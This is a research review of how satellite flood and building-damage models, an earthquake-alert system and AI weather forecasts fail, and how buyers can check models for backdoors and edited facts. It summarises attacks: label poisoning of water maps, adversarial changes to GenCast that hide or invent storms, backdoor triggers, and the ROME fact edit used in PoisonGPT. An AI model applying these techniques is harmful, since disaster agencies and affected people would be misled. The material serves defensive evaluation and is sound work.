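Clouds often cover a flood, so mappers rely mainly on radar, which works in any weather and at night. *Geospatial Artificial Intelligence for Satellite-Based Flood Extent Mapping* (Lee and Li, 2025) explains how radar shows water. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and measures what comes back. Rough ground scatters part of each pulse back to the satellite and looks bright in the image, while open water reflects the pulse away and looks dark. A segmentation model learns to outline the dark areas.

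Tarmac, like water, is smooth and looks dark on radar, so a model can mistake a car park for a pond, which is an error of commission. Buildings cause the opposite error, an omission. A radar pulse that reaches a flooded street can bounce off the water, hit a wall and return to the satellite, which makes the street look bright instead of dark. Flooded vegetation has a similar effect. Radar is therefore weakest in flooded towns, where omissions matter most. Lee and Li don't give miss rates for these cases.

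Analysts often estimate flood damage by laying the flood outline over a land-use map. The land-use map may be out of date or have a different resolution from the flood map, which Lee and Li say can make the estimates too low or too high. For example, if the flood map's pixels are 10 metres wide, a flooded street six metres wide can't fill one.

### Damaged buildings in intact streets

Neighbouring houses usually face the same wind or shaking and are often built in the same way, so damage to one is a good clue to damage to the others. A model can therefore score well on xBD by assessing the damage around a building instead of the building itself. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*.

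xBD's test set contains 53,850 buildings. For 43,056 of them, at least three quarters of the neighbours (all buildings within about 30 metres) had the same damage grade as the building itself. Only 704 were damaged buildings with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours damaged. A gas explosion, a missile or the edge of a tornado can cause such isolated damage.

The nine models correctly graded 94 to 96 per cent of the buildings that matched their neighbours, but they graded 32 to 50 per cent of the isolated damaged ones as intact. These errors barely affect the overall scores, because even the worst model missed only about 349 isolated buildings, or 0.65 per cent of the test set. The winner of xView2, a competition based on xBD, had the best overall score of the nine but came fifth on buildings that differ from their neighbours.

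An isolated damaged building may simply be harder to recognise, so these figures don't prove that the models rely on the surroundings. To test this, Guo and colleagues cut damaged buildings out of damaged streets, each with a four-pixel rim, and pasted them onto open ground among intact buildings in other pictures. They did this in both the "before" and "after" images and left the buildings' pixels unchanged. They also moved intact buildings into heavily damaged streets, and sampled 500 buildings for each direction.

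In disasters other than floods, the models still graded only 11 to 23 per cent of damaged buildings as damaged after Guo and colleagues pasted them into intact streets. They graded 73 to 87 per cent of intact buildings as damaged after these were pasted into damaged streets. Pasting could have left unnatural edges that confused the models, but edges alone are unlikely to explain errors in both directions. When the researchers removed the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still graded 56 to 89 per cent of the empty sites as damaged.

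This is strong evidence that the surroundings drive the grade in seven of the models. Guo and colleagues extend the conclusion to all nine but give no results from the move for the two models that receive the footprint as an input, though those two missed isolated damage about as often as the other seven.

A model can miss isolated destroyed buildings even when its images show little of their surroundings. Guo and colleagues trained another model on images cropped to the building and a four-pixel rim. Moving a building hardly affected this model's grades, but the model still missed 38 to 46 per cent of the isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed streets. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that isolated damaged buildings are rare in the training set, which has only 4,742 of them, and that one collapsed house may look different from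 a field of debris.

Wrong labels could also explain some of the apparent misses. In *xFBD* (2022), Melamed and colleagues found that damage labels in xBD often reflect a building's context more than its own appearance. If annotators marked some undamaged houses as destroyed, a model that correctly graded them as intact would appear to miss damage. The true miss rate would then be below 38 to 46 per cent, though nobody has measured by how much.

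Melamed and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the five best xView2 models were "surprisingly blind" to single damaged buildings pasted into intact scenes. Seven of the models that Guo and colleagues tested detected only 1 to 6 per cent of these buildings. The test is harder than real conditions because the "after" image is a copy of the "before" image except for one house, whereas real images taken weeks apart also differ in light, shadow and parked cars.

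Floods are an exception because the Joint Damage Scale grades flood damage by the water around a building. A model that uses the surroundings is therefore following the definition. The tight crop lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four damage grades, by 0.09 for floods and only 0.01 for other disasters.

### A remedy that mostly removes false alarms

Guo and colleagues propose adding two small models to an existing one without retraining it. One is the model that sees only a tight crop of the building. The other also sees the surroundings, but during training they often swapped in the surroundings of another building from the same disaster, so the neighbours were no longer a reliable clue. They also increased fivefold how often this model saw buildings that differ from their neighbours.

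The three models each give a probability for every grade. The method multiplies these and picks the grade with the largest product:

grade = argmax over c of p₁(c) × p₂(c) × p₃(c)

Here c is a grade and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities from the three models. In a simplified example with two grades, the existing model gives an isolated ruin an 80 per cent chance of being intact, the second model gives 60 per cent, and the tightly cropped model gives 5 per cent. The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024 for "intact" and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076 for "damaged", so the map shows damage. Two of the three models gave "intact" the higher probability, but the third model's probabilities were extreme enough to outweigh them. For floods, the method uses only the existing model.

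The table gives the results for xBD in per cent.

| Model | Isolated damage missed | Missed with the remedy | Intact buildings called damaged after a move | Called damaged with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChangeOS (ResNet-101)** | 49.6 | 41.5 | 82 | 31 |
| **ChangeOS (Swin-T)** | 43.5 | 40.6 | 76 | 43 |
| **xView2 winner** | 39.6 | 38.1 | 87 | 27 |
| **ChangeStar** | 34.9 | 34.5 | 86 | 44 |
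| **Strong Baseline** | 32.1 | 34.6 | 78 | 40 |
| **DisasterAdaptiveNet** | 34.7 | 35.0 | 73 | 44 |
| **MambaBDA-S** | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78 | 32 |
| **Damage-TriageFormer** | 36.6 | 37.7 | not given | not given |
| **KR-GAT** | 43.8 | 40.7 | not given | not given |

The remedy slightly improved every model's overall score and greatly reduced false damage in the moving test, but it did much less to reduce real omissions. Averaged over the nine models, the share of isolated damaged buildings missed fell only from about 39 to 38 per cent, and for three models it rose. Guo and colleagues report the gain using a measure that averages missed and false damage, and most of the gain comes from the models marking fewer intact buildings as damaged. The remedy is therefore unlikely to help relief agencies much in finding overlooked survivors in disasters like those in xBD.

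The remedy helped more in İslahiye, a Turkish town that was badly damaged by an earthquake in February 2023 and was not in any of the models' training data. Of 2,496 buildings there, 104 were damaged and 72 destroyed. Without the remedy, ChangeOS found about one of the 72 destroyed buildings, and the two other models tested found just over 30 per cent. With it, the three models found between 32 and 42 per cent, so they still missed most of them. xBD may also understate the problem, because 43 per cent of the damaged or destroyed buildings in İslahiye stood among mostly intact ones, compared with 10 per cent in xBD's non-flood disasters.

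Guo and colleagues tested a remedy that Melamed and colleagues had proposed earlier, retraining a model on pictures with ruins pasted into them. The retrained model detected 88 per cent of pasted ruins. On real isolated buildings, it detected slightly more damage than before but also raised more false alarms, so it did no better overall.

### New disasters and different sensors

The test images in xBD come from events that are also in the training set, as Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan point out in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024). Nearly all of the xBD results above therefore come from models that had already been trained on images of the same disasters, an advantage that a team mapping a new earthquake doesn't have.

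The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge tested how well models that map building damage work on new disasters. Its dataset, BRIGHT, pairs an optical image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it. Teams could submit up to 20 entries a day for scoring on events they knew, and the organisers then tested their models on two new events. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports that the leading teams' scores were 70 to 86 per cent lower on the new events. The team that won on the familiar events scored 0.513 on those and 0.069 on the new ones. Teams' ranks on the familiar events also predicted their ranks on the new ones poorly, with a correlation of 0.35.

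Some of this drop was probably due to the competition itself, because teams that submit repeatedly can tune a model to the scoreboard. When the second-place team tested its own model by leaving one known event out of training, the score fell by 44 per cent, from 0.267 to 0.148. That fall may be closer to the effect of an unfamiliar event alone, though the figure comes from one team.

A model can learn to recognise the disaster instead of the damage. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) tested methods for detecting whether an image tile contains a damaged building. It compared them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen damaged tile gets a higher score than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Guessing gives 0.5. On disasters included in training, a method that used no images and knew only which disaster each tile came from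 reached 0.821 on tiles from xBD and 0.715 on BRIGHT, because some disasters damage far more tiles than others. On disasters left out of training, two image-based methods scored lower, with 0.700 and 0.727 on xBD and 0.616 and 0.642 on BRIGHT.

Damage-mapping models can perform poorly even on a familiar type of disaster. In *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer* (2026), Hasan and Yeum trained the KR-GAT model on xBD, which includes several hurricanes, and applied it without further training to damage from Hurricane Ida. Its macro-F1 was 0.335, compared with 0.793 when Guo and colleagues tested the same method on xBD. Its F1 scores on the Ida images ranged from 0.13 to 0.71 across damage grades.

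*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for such losses. Damage looks different from one disaster to the next, since fire and water leave different traces, and the share of damaged buildings also changes. A change in that share can cause omissions even when the model interprets the image correctly. Suppose a building has an appearance that is four times as common among destroyed buildings as among standing ones. In an area where one building in ten is destroyed, the probability that this one is destroyed is about 31 per cent (odds of 4 × 1/9), so "standing" is the better answer. In an area where half the buildings are destroyed, the probability is 80 per cent. A model trained on the first area will tend to miss such buildings in the second.

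Models miss more damaged buildings when the sensor changes. The five models that Guo and colleagues tested on BRIGHT's radar images missed 88 to 92 per cent of isolated damaged buildings, even though the images cover disasters included in training. The remedy didn't help, and even the tightly cropped model found only 12 per cent. A single damaged building seems to leave too weak a trace in radar. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) concludes that performance on new events and regions "remains an open difficulty", even for recent foundation models.

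### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which doesn't use images, produced one of the clearest omissions in a working disaster service. The motion sensor in a stationary phone can pick up an earthquake's fast first waves (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines reports from many phones to estimate where the earthquake is and how strong it is. If the estimated strength is high enough, people farther away get a warning before the slower, more damaging waves arrive. A "Be Aware" alert warns of light shaking, while a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a silenced phone.

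Two large earthquakes on 6 February 2023 killed more than 55,000 people. The first, of magnitude 7.8, struck southern Turkey at 4.17 am, and Google's earthquake alert system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases about 22,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent 469 of its louder Take Action alerts, although ten million people were close enough to need one and could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. Half a million people got the quieter alert, which probably woke few of them. The system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for the second earthquake.

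Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that Google's old algorithm monitored an earthquake for only ten seconds, which was too short for such a large one, and that the new one monitors it for 30. Google also became more selective about which phones it uses, because some noisy ones had responded late. When Google ran the new algorithm on the first earthquake, the magnitude estimate began at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. The system would then have sent 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

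The re-run shows that the phones' signals contained enough information for a much better warning. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because Google revised the algorithm after studying this one. A later earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, in north-western Turkey, is a more independent test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system alerted over 16 million users, with 90 per cent true positives and 99 per cent precision, which suggests an omission error of about 10 per cent. However, that earthquake had a magnitude of 6.2, and the 2023 failure was specific to a very large one. In Venezuela, the system sent 1.4 million of its strongest alerts on 24 June 2026, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but this number doesn't show how many people should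 have received one.

Very large earthquakes are also hard for other systems. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* ran EPIC, an algorithm designed for seismometers, on the 2023 sequence. EPIC's highest magnitude estimate for the first earthquake was 6.72, which is too low but far closer than 4.9. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that another phone network, which people join by installing an app, gave up to 58 seconds' warning of the same earthquake, so using phones was not in itself the obstacle.

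Stogaitis reports that the median error of Google's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 312 earthquakes detected a month. But one estimate that is wrong by three magnitudes barely changes a median over thousands of earthquakes.

The failure was mainly ordinary error, and nobody had corrupted anything. The noisy phones supplied poor data, but the short monitoring window was a design choice.

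### Wrong labels in radar water mapping

A limited literature search found no attack aimed directly at a building-damage model. The tests that moved and pasted buildings were diagnostic, but they show that changing a building's surroundings can change its damage grade. An attacker might exploit this, though the search found no study that tried to do so under realistic conditions. The closest experiments on deliberate corruption concern water maps and weather forecasts.

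Kothari, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation*, corrupted the labels used to train a model to recognise water. They collected 1,263 radar images of the Amazon basin, each with a mask that marks every pixel as water or land. They shrank the water in a third of the training and validation masks, enlarged it in another third and left the rest unchanged. They made the changes along the banks, where an unskilled annotator is most likely to make mistakes. Each level of corruption set an upper limit on the share of an image's pixels that they changed. They trained a U-Net at each level and tested it on 253 images.

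The table shows the results in per cent, with recall and precision converted to omission and commission errors.

| Corruption level | Omission error | Commission error | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 13.1 | 10.4 | 95.5 |
| **2** | 12.7 | 10.4 | 95.5 |
| **12** | 13.6 | 10.1 | 95.5 |
| **15** | 13.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| **17** | 14.6 | 9.7 | 95.2 |
| **20** | 17.0 | 9.8 | 94.6 |
| **25** | 24.1 | 12.5 | 92.0 |
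| **30** | 41.2 | 18.2 | 82.8 |

Corruption of up to 17 per cent made little difference to how much water the model missed. Differences of half a point are probably noise, since the model trained with 2 per cent corruption missed slightly less water than the one trained with none. Beyond 20 per cent, the model missed more and more water. One likely reason is that shrinking the masks erased some narrow rivers, so the model learned to treat similar rivers as land.

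Kothari and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but it resembles careless labelling more than sabotage. They spread the errors across the whole training set and did not test narrow poisoning, which a saboteur would be more likely to use. Their results show that corrupting labels broadly is an inefficient way to make a model miss water. Corrupting two thirds of the masks at the 17 per cent level would add only 1.5 percentage points to an omission error that was already 13.1 per cent.

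At least part of that 13.1 per cent comes from ordinary model weakness, since the clean model and three newer ones all failed to trace the narrowest tributaries. Some of it comes from errors in the masks, which Kothari and colleagues made from optical images. A few masks were wrong because an optical image was incomplete or because they had set the threshold between water and land badly. In those places the model could map the river correctly and still score lower.

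### Hiding or inventing extreme weather

An attack on a weather forecast could cause harm before a disaster begins. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast takes two successive descriptions of the global atmosphere, predicts the next one and repeats the process. Each description is a grid of 65,160 points with over five million values, such as temperature and wind. Weather centres build the grid by combining observations, mostly from satellites, with an earlier short-range forecast.

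Imgrund and colleagues calculated small changes that would push the forecast for a chosen place in a chosen direction, and added them to two such grids. The changes averaged zero for each variable, and their size could not exceed 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual difference between the short-range forecast and the finished grid. They consider this less than the influence of one satellite, because about a hundred contribute to the grid. They also say the attack alters less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but the experiment limited how much the values changed, not how many changed.

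To create false forecasts of extreme weather, they chose 100 large towns and cities and a random time in 2022 for each, then altered the grids from two days earlier. They counted a result as extreme if it differed from normal by more than the 99th percentile of past yearly maxima. On average, changes of about 0.08 per cent were enough to produce forecasts of extreme wind or heat, and changes of less than 0.05 per cent were enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25 per cent, the attack raised the forecast wind by 30.7 metres per second averaged over 12 hours (about the strength of a weak hurricane's peak winds), the temperature by 24.6°C, or the rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours.

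The researchers also tried to hide three real events, with changes made two and a half days before each reached its peak. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which hit India and Bangladesh in 2020, the storm released its rain at sea and faded before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 removed the extreme temperatures but went too far, predicting 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question in a heat wave. These three chosen examples show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it would work.

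The changes were very difficult to detect. Imgrund and colleagues tested for extra noise, on the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows exactly how much noise the grid normally contains. The test detected about 3 per cent of the attacks that added false extreme wind or heat and 0.2 per cent of those that added false rain. It detected most attacks made with two older methods, which needed larger changes for the same result.

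This was a laboratory demonstration on past weather data, and a real attacker would face several obstacles. The attack requires GenCast's weights, which are public, but a weather service could keep its own model private. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid, whereas someone who controls a satellite can change only the observations that go into it. Weather centres also issue new forecasts regularly, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that the restrictions they set make the experiment realistic anyway. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that altered observations would pass through a weather centre's processing and still have the intended effect.

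A hidden storm could also leave a gap in the damage map. Lee and Li note that acquiring satellite images takes most of the time needed to map a flood, so agencies have to anticipate where they will need images and request them early. If the forecast shows the storm fading at sea, they may not request images. This sequence is conjecture, though each step is an ordinary part of disaster work.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary miss

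The two kinds of attack escape notice for different reasons. Altered weather observations can produce a huge error, but the changes are smaller than the noise that weather data always contains. The corrupted labels in the water maps are obvious to anyone who compares them with a good image, but at moderate levels of corruption their effect on the finished map is small compared with the errors the model makes anyway.

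A high ordinary miss rate makes the cause of any one omission hard to establish. Suppose someone has targeted one in every 1,000 isolated damaged buildings, and the model always misses the targeted ones. If it also misses 39 per cent of the others, the average for the nine models on xBD, then the chance that a missed building was a target is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.39) ≈ 0.0026

or about one in 390. If the model missed only 1 per cent of the others, the chance would be about one in 11. An investigator who finds a missed building would have good reason to suspect tampering only if the model is normally reliable.

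Counting missed buildings doesn't help much to reveal an attack either. At a miss rate of 39 per cent, the model misses about 275 of 704 isolated damaged buildings, with a standard deviation of 13 from chance alone. If an attacker hid ten of these buildings at random, the model would have missed about four of them anyway, so the total would rise by only about six, which is well within chance variation.

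Attacks would be even harder to notice in maps of a new disaster. If accuracy dropped as much as it did in the BRIGHT Challenge, people would naturally assume that the map was poor because the model had never encountered such an event, and they would usually be right. Tampering may not be worth the effort for someone who wants to conceal the destruction of a single building in an intact street, because the models already miss such a building about four times in ten on xBD and about nine times in ten on radar images.

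## Checking a model before it is put to use

A disaster agency rarely trains an image model from scratch. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1 per cent of participants used third-party weights. How closely an agency can examine a third-party model depends on what the supplier provides. Some suppliers only let users query the model online, others deliver the weights, and a few also publish the training data.

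### What signed weights and dataset records prove

To sign a model, the publisher runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string. The publisher then signs the string with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it.

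A buyer who checks a model's signature still has to know whose key made it. Anyone who registers a misspelled name such as "EleuterAI" can create a key and validly sign an altered model, so a signature would have exposed PoisonGPT only to someone who compared the key with EleutherAI's. A valid signature also does not show how the model behaves, since a developer who does not know that the training images were poisoned will still sign the model.

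A signature also covers the file only as it was when it was signed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an agency that adapts a model has to sign its own version. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes research attacks that flip bits in a computer's memory once the model is running, which a check at download can't detect.

A dataset record lists each training image or document with its source, its date, its hash and, ideally, the person who labelled it. If a contractor's labels turn out to be bad, the developer can find every model trained on them. But the record can't show that a label is right, because an airport image labelled "bare land" still has a valid hash. A list of addresses isn't enough for web text, because a page may change after it is listed and before the developer downloads it.

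With complete records, the code and enough computing power, a buyer could repeat the training and compare the result with the model supplied. This is realistic for a small fine-tuned classifier, but few agencies could afford it for a geospatial foundation model.

### Building a probe set

Rao and colleagues proposed comparing versions of a model on geographic common sense, but they did not specify which questions to ask or how large a shift in truthfulness or harmfulness should cause alarm.

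A probe set that takes a fixed number of places from each combination of region, type and importance is better than a random sample of the world's places, which would consist mostly of places the agency never asks about. Region matters because accuracy may differ between regions even in an unaltered model. Type matters because someone who wants to misdirect relief trucks would change facts about bridges rather than lakes. Importance should mean the harm a wrong answer would do, which has little to do with fame, so the only bridge into a valley ranks high even if just ten web pages mention it.

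Each place needs one plain question for the main comparison and several in reserve. The reserve questions can use another name for the place, reverse the main question ("Which bridges cross this river?"), or ask for something that depends on the answer, such as a route. Each correct answer should have a date and come from evidence that the supplier doesn't control, or the probe set will repeat the mistakes of an outdated database. For disputed territory, recording the model's answer makes more sense than marking it right or wrong.

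The agency should keep the questions private, because anyone who knows them can defeat the test: a supplier can train the model on them, and an attacker can falsify only facts about places they don't cover. An image model can be tested in the same way with a fixed set of images of known sites, taken on several dates.

### Comparing two versions

In an invented example, an agency has 2,400 questions, each about a different place. They cover four regions, three place types and two levels of importance, which makes 24 groups of 100. The agency asks the old and new versions of a model the same questions.

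| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,950 | 90 |
| **Old version wrong** | 96 | 264 |

The old version answered 2,040 questions correctly and the new one 2,046, so the overall score rose from 85 to 85.25 per cent. However, 186 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The next table shows one of the 24 groups, important river crossings in the northern region.

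| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 72 | 16 |
| **Old version wrong** | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy in this group fell from 88 to 74 per cent. Only the 18 answers that changed can show whether the new version is better or worse. If retraining had merely reshuffled the model's answers, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 16 or more of the 18 would turn from right to wrong is then

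(153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.00066

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get 16, 17 and 18 losses. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired answers. With 24 groups, the chance that luck would produce such a loss in at least one is still only about 1.6 per cent.

General drift, by contrast, changes answers in both directions: on the other 2,300 questions, 74 answers got worse and 94 got better. Some of these changes may not come from the new training, because many chatbots pick their words partly at random. Asking the old version every question twice shows how many answers change from randomness alone.

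A loss concentrated in one group isn't proof of an attack, since the developer may have dropped a regional map from the training data. The model has probably just lost some knowledge if the 16 wrong answers are unrelated. But if 14 of them send the traveller to the same crossing, they probably share a cause, and someone should check whether the other bridges have closed.

The reserve questions can then help identify the cause. After a direct edit to the weights, a model often still gives the old answer when the question is reversed or uses another name, whereas training on varied false documents tends to change related answers too. These patterns come from experiments on other subjects, so they are at best clues to the cause.

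A single altered bridge would be only one of the 90 answers that got worse, so counts can't reveal it. One person could read all 90 answers in seven and a half hours, at five minutes each, and the agency could begin with the places where an error would do the most harm.

The method has two larger gaps. A probe set checks only the places its questions cover. If the country has 60,000 places that matter, 2,400 questions, each about a different place, will miss a single altered one 96 per cent of the time. The comparison also works only if the old version was sound, because two versions compromised in the same way would give matching answers.

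### Reconstructing a trigger

An ordinary probe set won't activate a backdoor, because the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the first method for reconstructing a trigger, exploits a side effect of the attack. If a model has a backdoor to "river", a small change is enough to make it label images of every other class "river", whereas a clean model should require changing a large part of each picture.

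For each class t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets where the pattern replaces the image:

minimise L(t, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + λ‖m‖₁

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a clean image and f is the model.
- L is large when the model gives the altered image any label other than t.
- ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask.
- λ sets how strongly the search prefers a small mask.

The goal of the search is a pattern that works on at least 99 per cent of images. The method then compares the mask sizes of all the classes to find any that are unusually small. Each class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 counts as suspicious.

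Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 75 pixels. The median is 67 and the median distance from it is 4.5, so the class with 12 pixels has an index of 55 / (1.4826 × 4.5), or about 8.2. No other class exceeds 1.2.

To run Neural Cleanse, the buyer needs the model's weights and some clean images, but not the training data. The running time grows with the number of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports 14.6 seconds per class for a face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,286 classes. The paper also notes that the method assumes the trigger covers a small area, so it may miss a pattern spread across the whole image.

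The method can also mistake a natural feature for a trigger. When *Pick your Poison* (2023) applied it to a model trained on small photographs, the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. In a model trained on satellite images, the method might similarly mistake a few blue pixels in a winding line for a "river" trigger.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) notes that Neural Cleanse can't examine a pre-trained model that doesn't yet have the attacker's target class. An agency using a geospatial foundation model can therefore run the test only after fine-tuning, on each model it derives from the original.

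### Outliers in the internal activations

If the buyer has the training data, it can look for poisoned images instead of a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, describes the best-known method. The method relies on a model labelling poisoned and clean images for different reasons. Most of the network still processes an airport with a trigger and the label "bare land" as an airport, so the internal values for that image should differ from those for real bare land.

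The buyer runs every training image of one class through the model and records the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons, in the last hidden layer. A statistical method compresses these long lists of numbers into a few dimensions, and a clustering algorithm divides the images into two groups. The silhouette score then measures how separate the groups are. For each image it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

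where a is the image's average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the other. If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. A high average suggests that the class contains two kinds of image, and a person should look at the smaller group.

Many satellite classes may divide naturally into groups, such as wide brown rivers and narrow green ones, which would make the score harder to interpret. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* says the method focuses on attacks that change labels. A buyer who receives only the model's weights cannot use the method.

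### Retraining on trusted data

A buyer can also try to remove any backdoor without searching for one first. The buyer continues training the model on a small set of images with trusted labels, hoping that the model will stop responding to the trigger. The buyer needs the model's weights and the trusted images for this, and will not learn whether the model had a backdoor.

Truong and colleagues tested this on photographs of flowers and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. A few rounds of clean training greatly reduced the attack's success without lowering accuracy. However, one network, NasNet, still gave the attacker's label for almost 20 per cent of images with a square trigger. The trusted set was also fairly large, with a quarter as many images as the poisoned one, so an agency with 200 checked images of its own district may not do as well.

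Newer methods try to direct the retraining more precisely. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, 2025) describes a method that penalises changes inside the model that move an image towards the attacker's class. But when Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 removal methods in 122,236 experiments, most of the newer ones were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

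### What happened on satellite images

*Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight defences on EuroSAT, a set of about 27,000 small satellite images in ten land-cover classes. The researchers planted backdoors that made models label any image containing the trigger as a river. The attack succeeded on every triggered image, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They made nine backdoored versions of each network, one for each trigger size.

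Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in five of the nine versions of the EfficientNet network but failed in most cases on the three other networks. On a small network with four convolutional layers, four later tools for reconstructing triggers each found only one or two of the nine backdoors, and activation clustering found one. TABOR, one of the four tools, found two but flagged more than one class as the attacker's target each time.

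Removing the backdoor worked better in some cases. Islam and colleagues added the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed to clean, correctly labelled images and trained the models on these. This cut the attack's success rate to below 20 per cent in five of the nine models, but in one the rate stayed at 100 per cent. Fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons that contribute least on clean images and then retrains the rest, failed for every trigger size.

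Satellite images can be harder to check than photographs because a trigger may appear in only some of their bands. EuroSAT images have 13 bands, most of them outside visible light. Islam and colleagues point out that tools such as Neural Cleanse assume the trigger appears in every band, and the defences generally did worse when it didn't.

Brewer had reached a similar result with Neural Cleanse and activation clustering. Both studies used simple triggers on models that classify small scenes, so it is unclear how well the defences would work on a model that outlines buildings or finds substations.

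Detection and segmentation models need their own checks, since methods that work for whole-image labels don't automatically carry over. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests whether the mix of classes has shifted across all the boxes a detector proposes, before it discards the overlapping ones. The test requires a few clean images and the share of each class in the training data. Across 288 detectors trained on ordinary photographs, it was right about 97 per cent of the time. This is promising for models that detect infrastructure, but the result may not hold for aerial or satellite images. Even at 97 per cent accuracy, if one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, about three alarms in four would be false.

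### How far to trust reported success

Most published backdoor defences report good results, but the datasets used to test them may help explain the failures on satellite images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on these defences and found that over 73 per cent had tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth had used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

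Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with the defences' default settings. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept the attack's success rate to about 1 per cent while the model still classified most clean images correctly. The other methods either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a model treated with Metasift classified only 12.6 per cent of clean images correctly, even when there was no attack. A buyer who chose a defence by its result on one of these datasets could therefore find that it performed badly on the other.

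Detection also depended on the type of attack. In a smaller test with ten poisoned models, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors found backdoors that used wrong labels and a visible patch, but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct. Results can also depend on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success varied widely under more than half of the defences.

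Abad and colleagues concede that these results may be somewhat too pessimistic, because tuning the settings would probably have helped several methods. But a buyer has no known backdoor to use for tuning. One sensible precaution is for the agency to plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its own model and check that the chosen tool finds it and does not flag a clean copy. Passing would show that the tool works on this kind of image, but it could still miss a different trigger.

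### Edited facts in language models

A buyer who has both the original weights and a suspect copy can subtract one from the other. After a single edit with ROME, the method used for PoisonGPT, only one matrix would differ, and the difference would be one column multiplied by one row. The buyer could use the row to identify the subject of the edit. The row is proportional to (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, so multiplying C by the row, written as a column, recovers the key kₑ up to scale. The buyer could then run a gazetteer's place names through the model and see which name produces the closest key. This follows from the formula, but an attacker could obscure the edit by fine-tuning the model afterwards, which would change many other weights.

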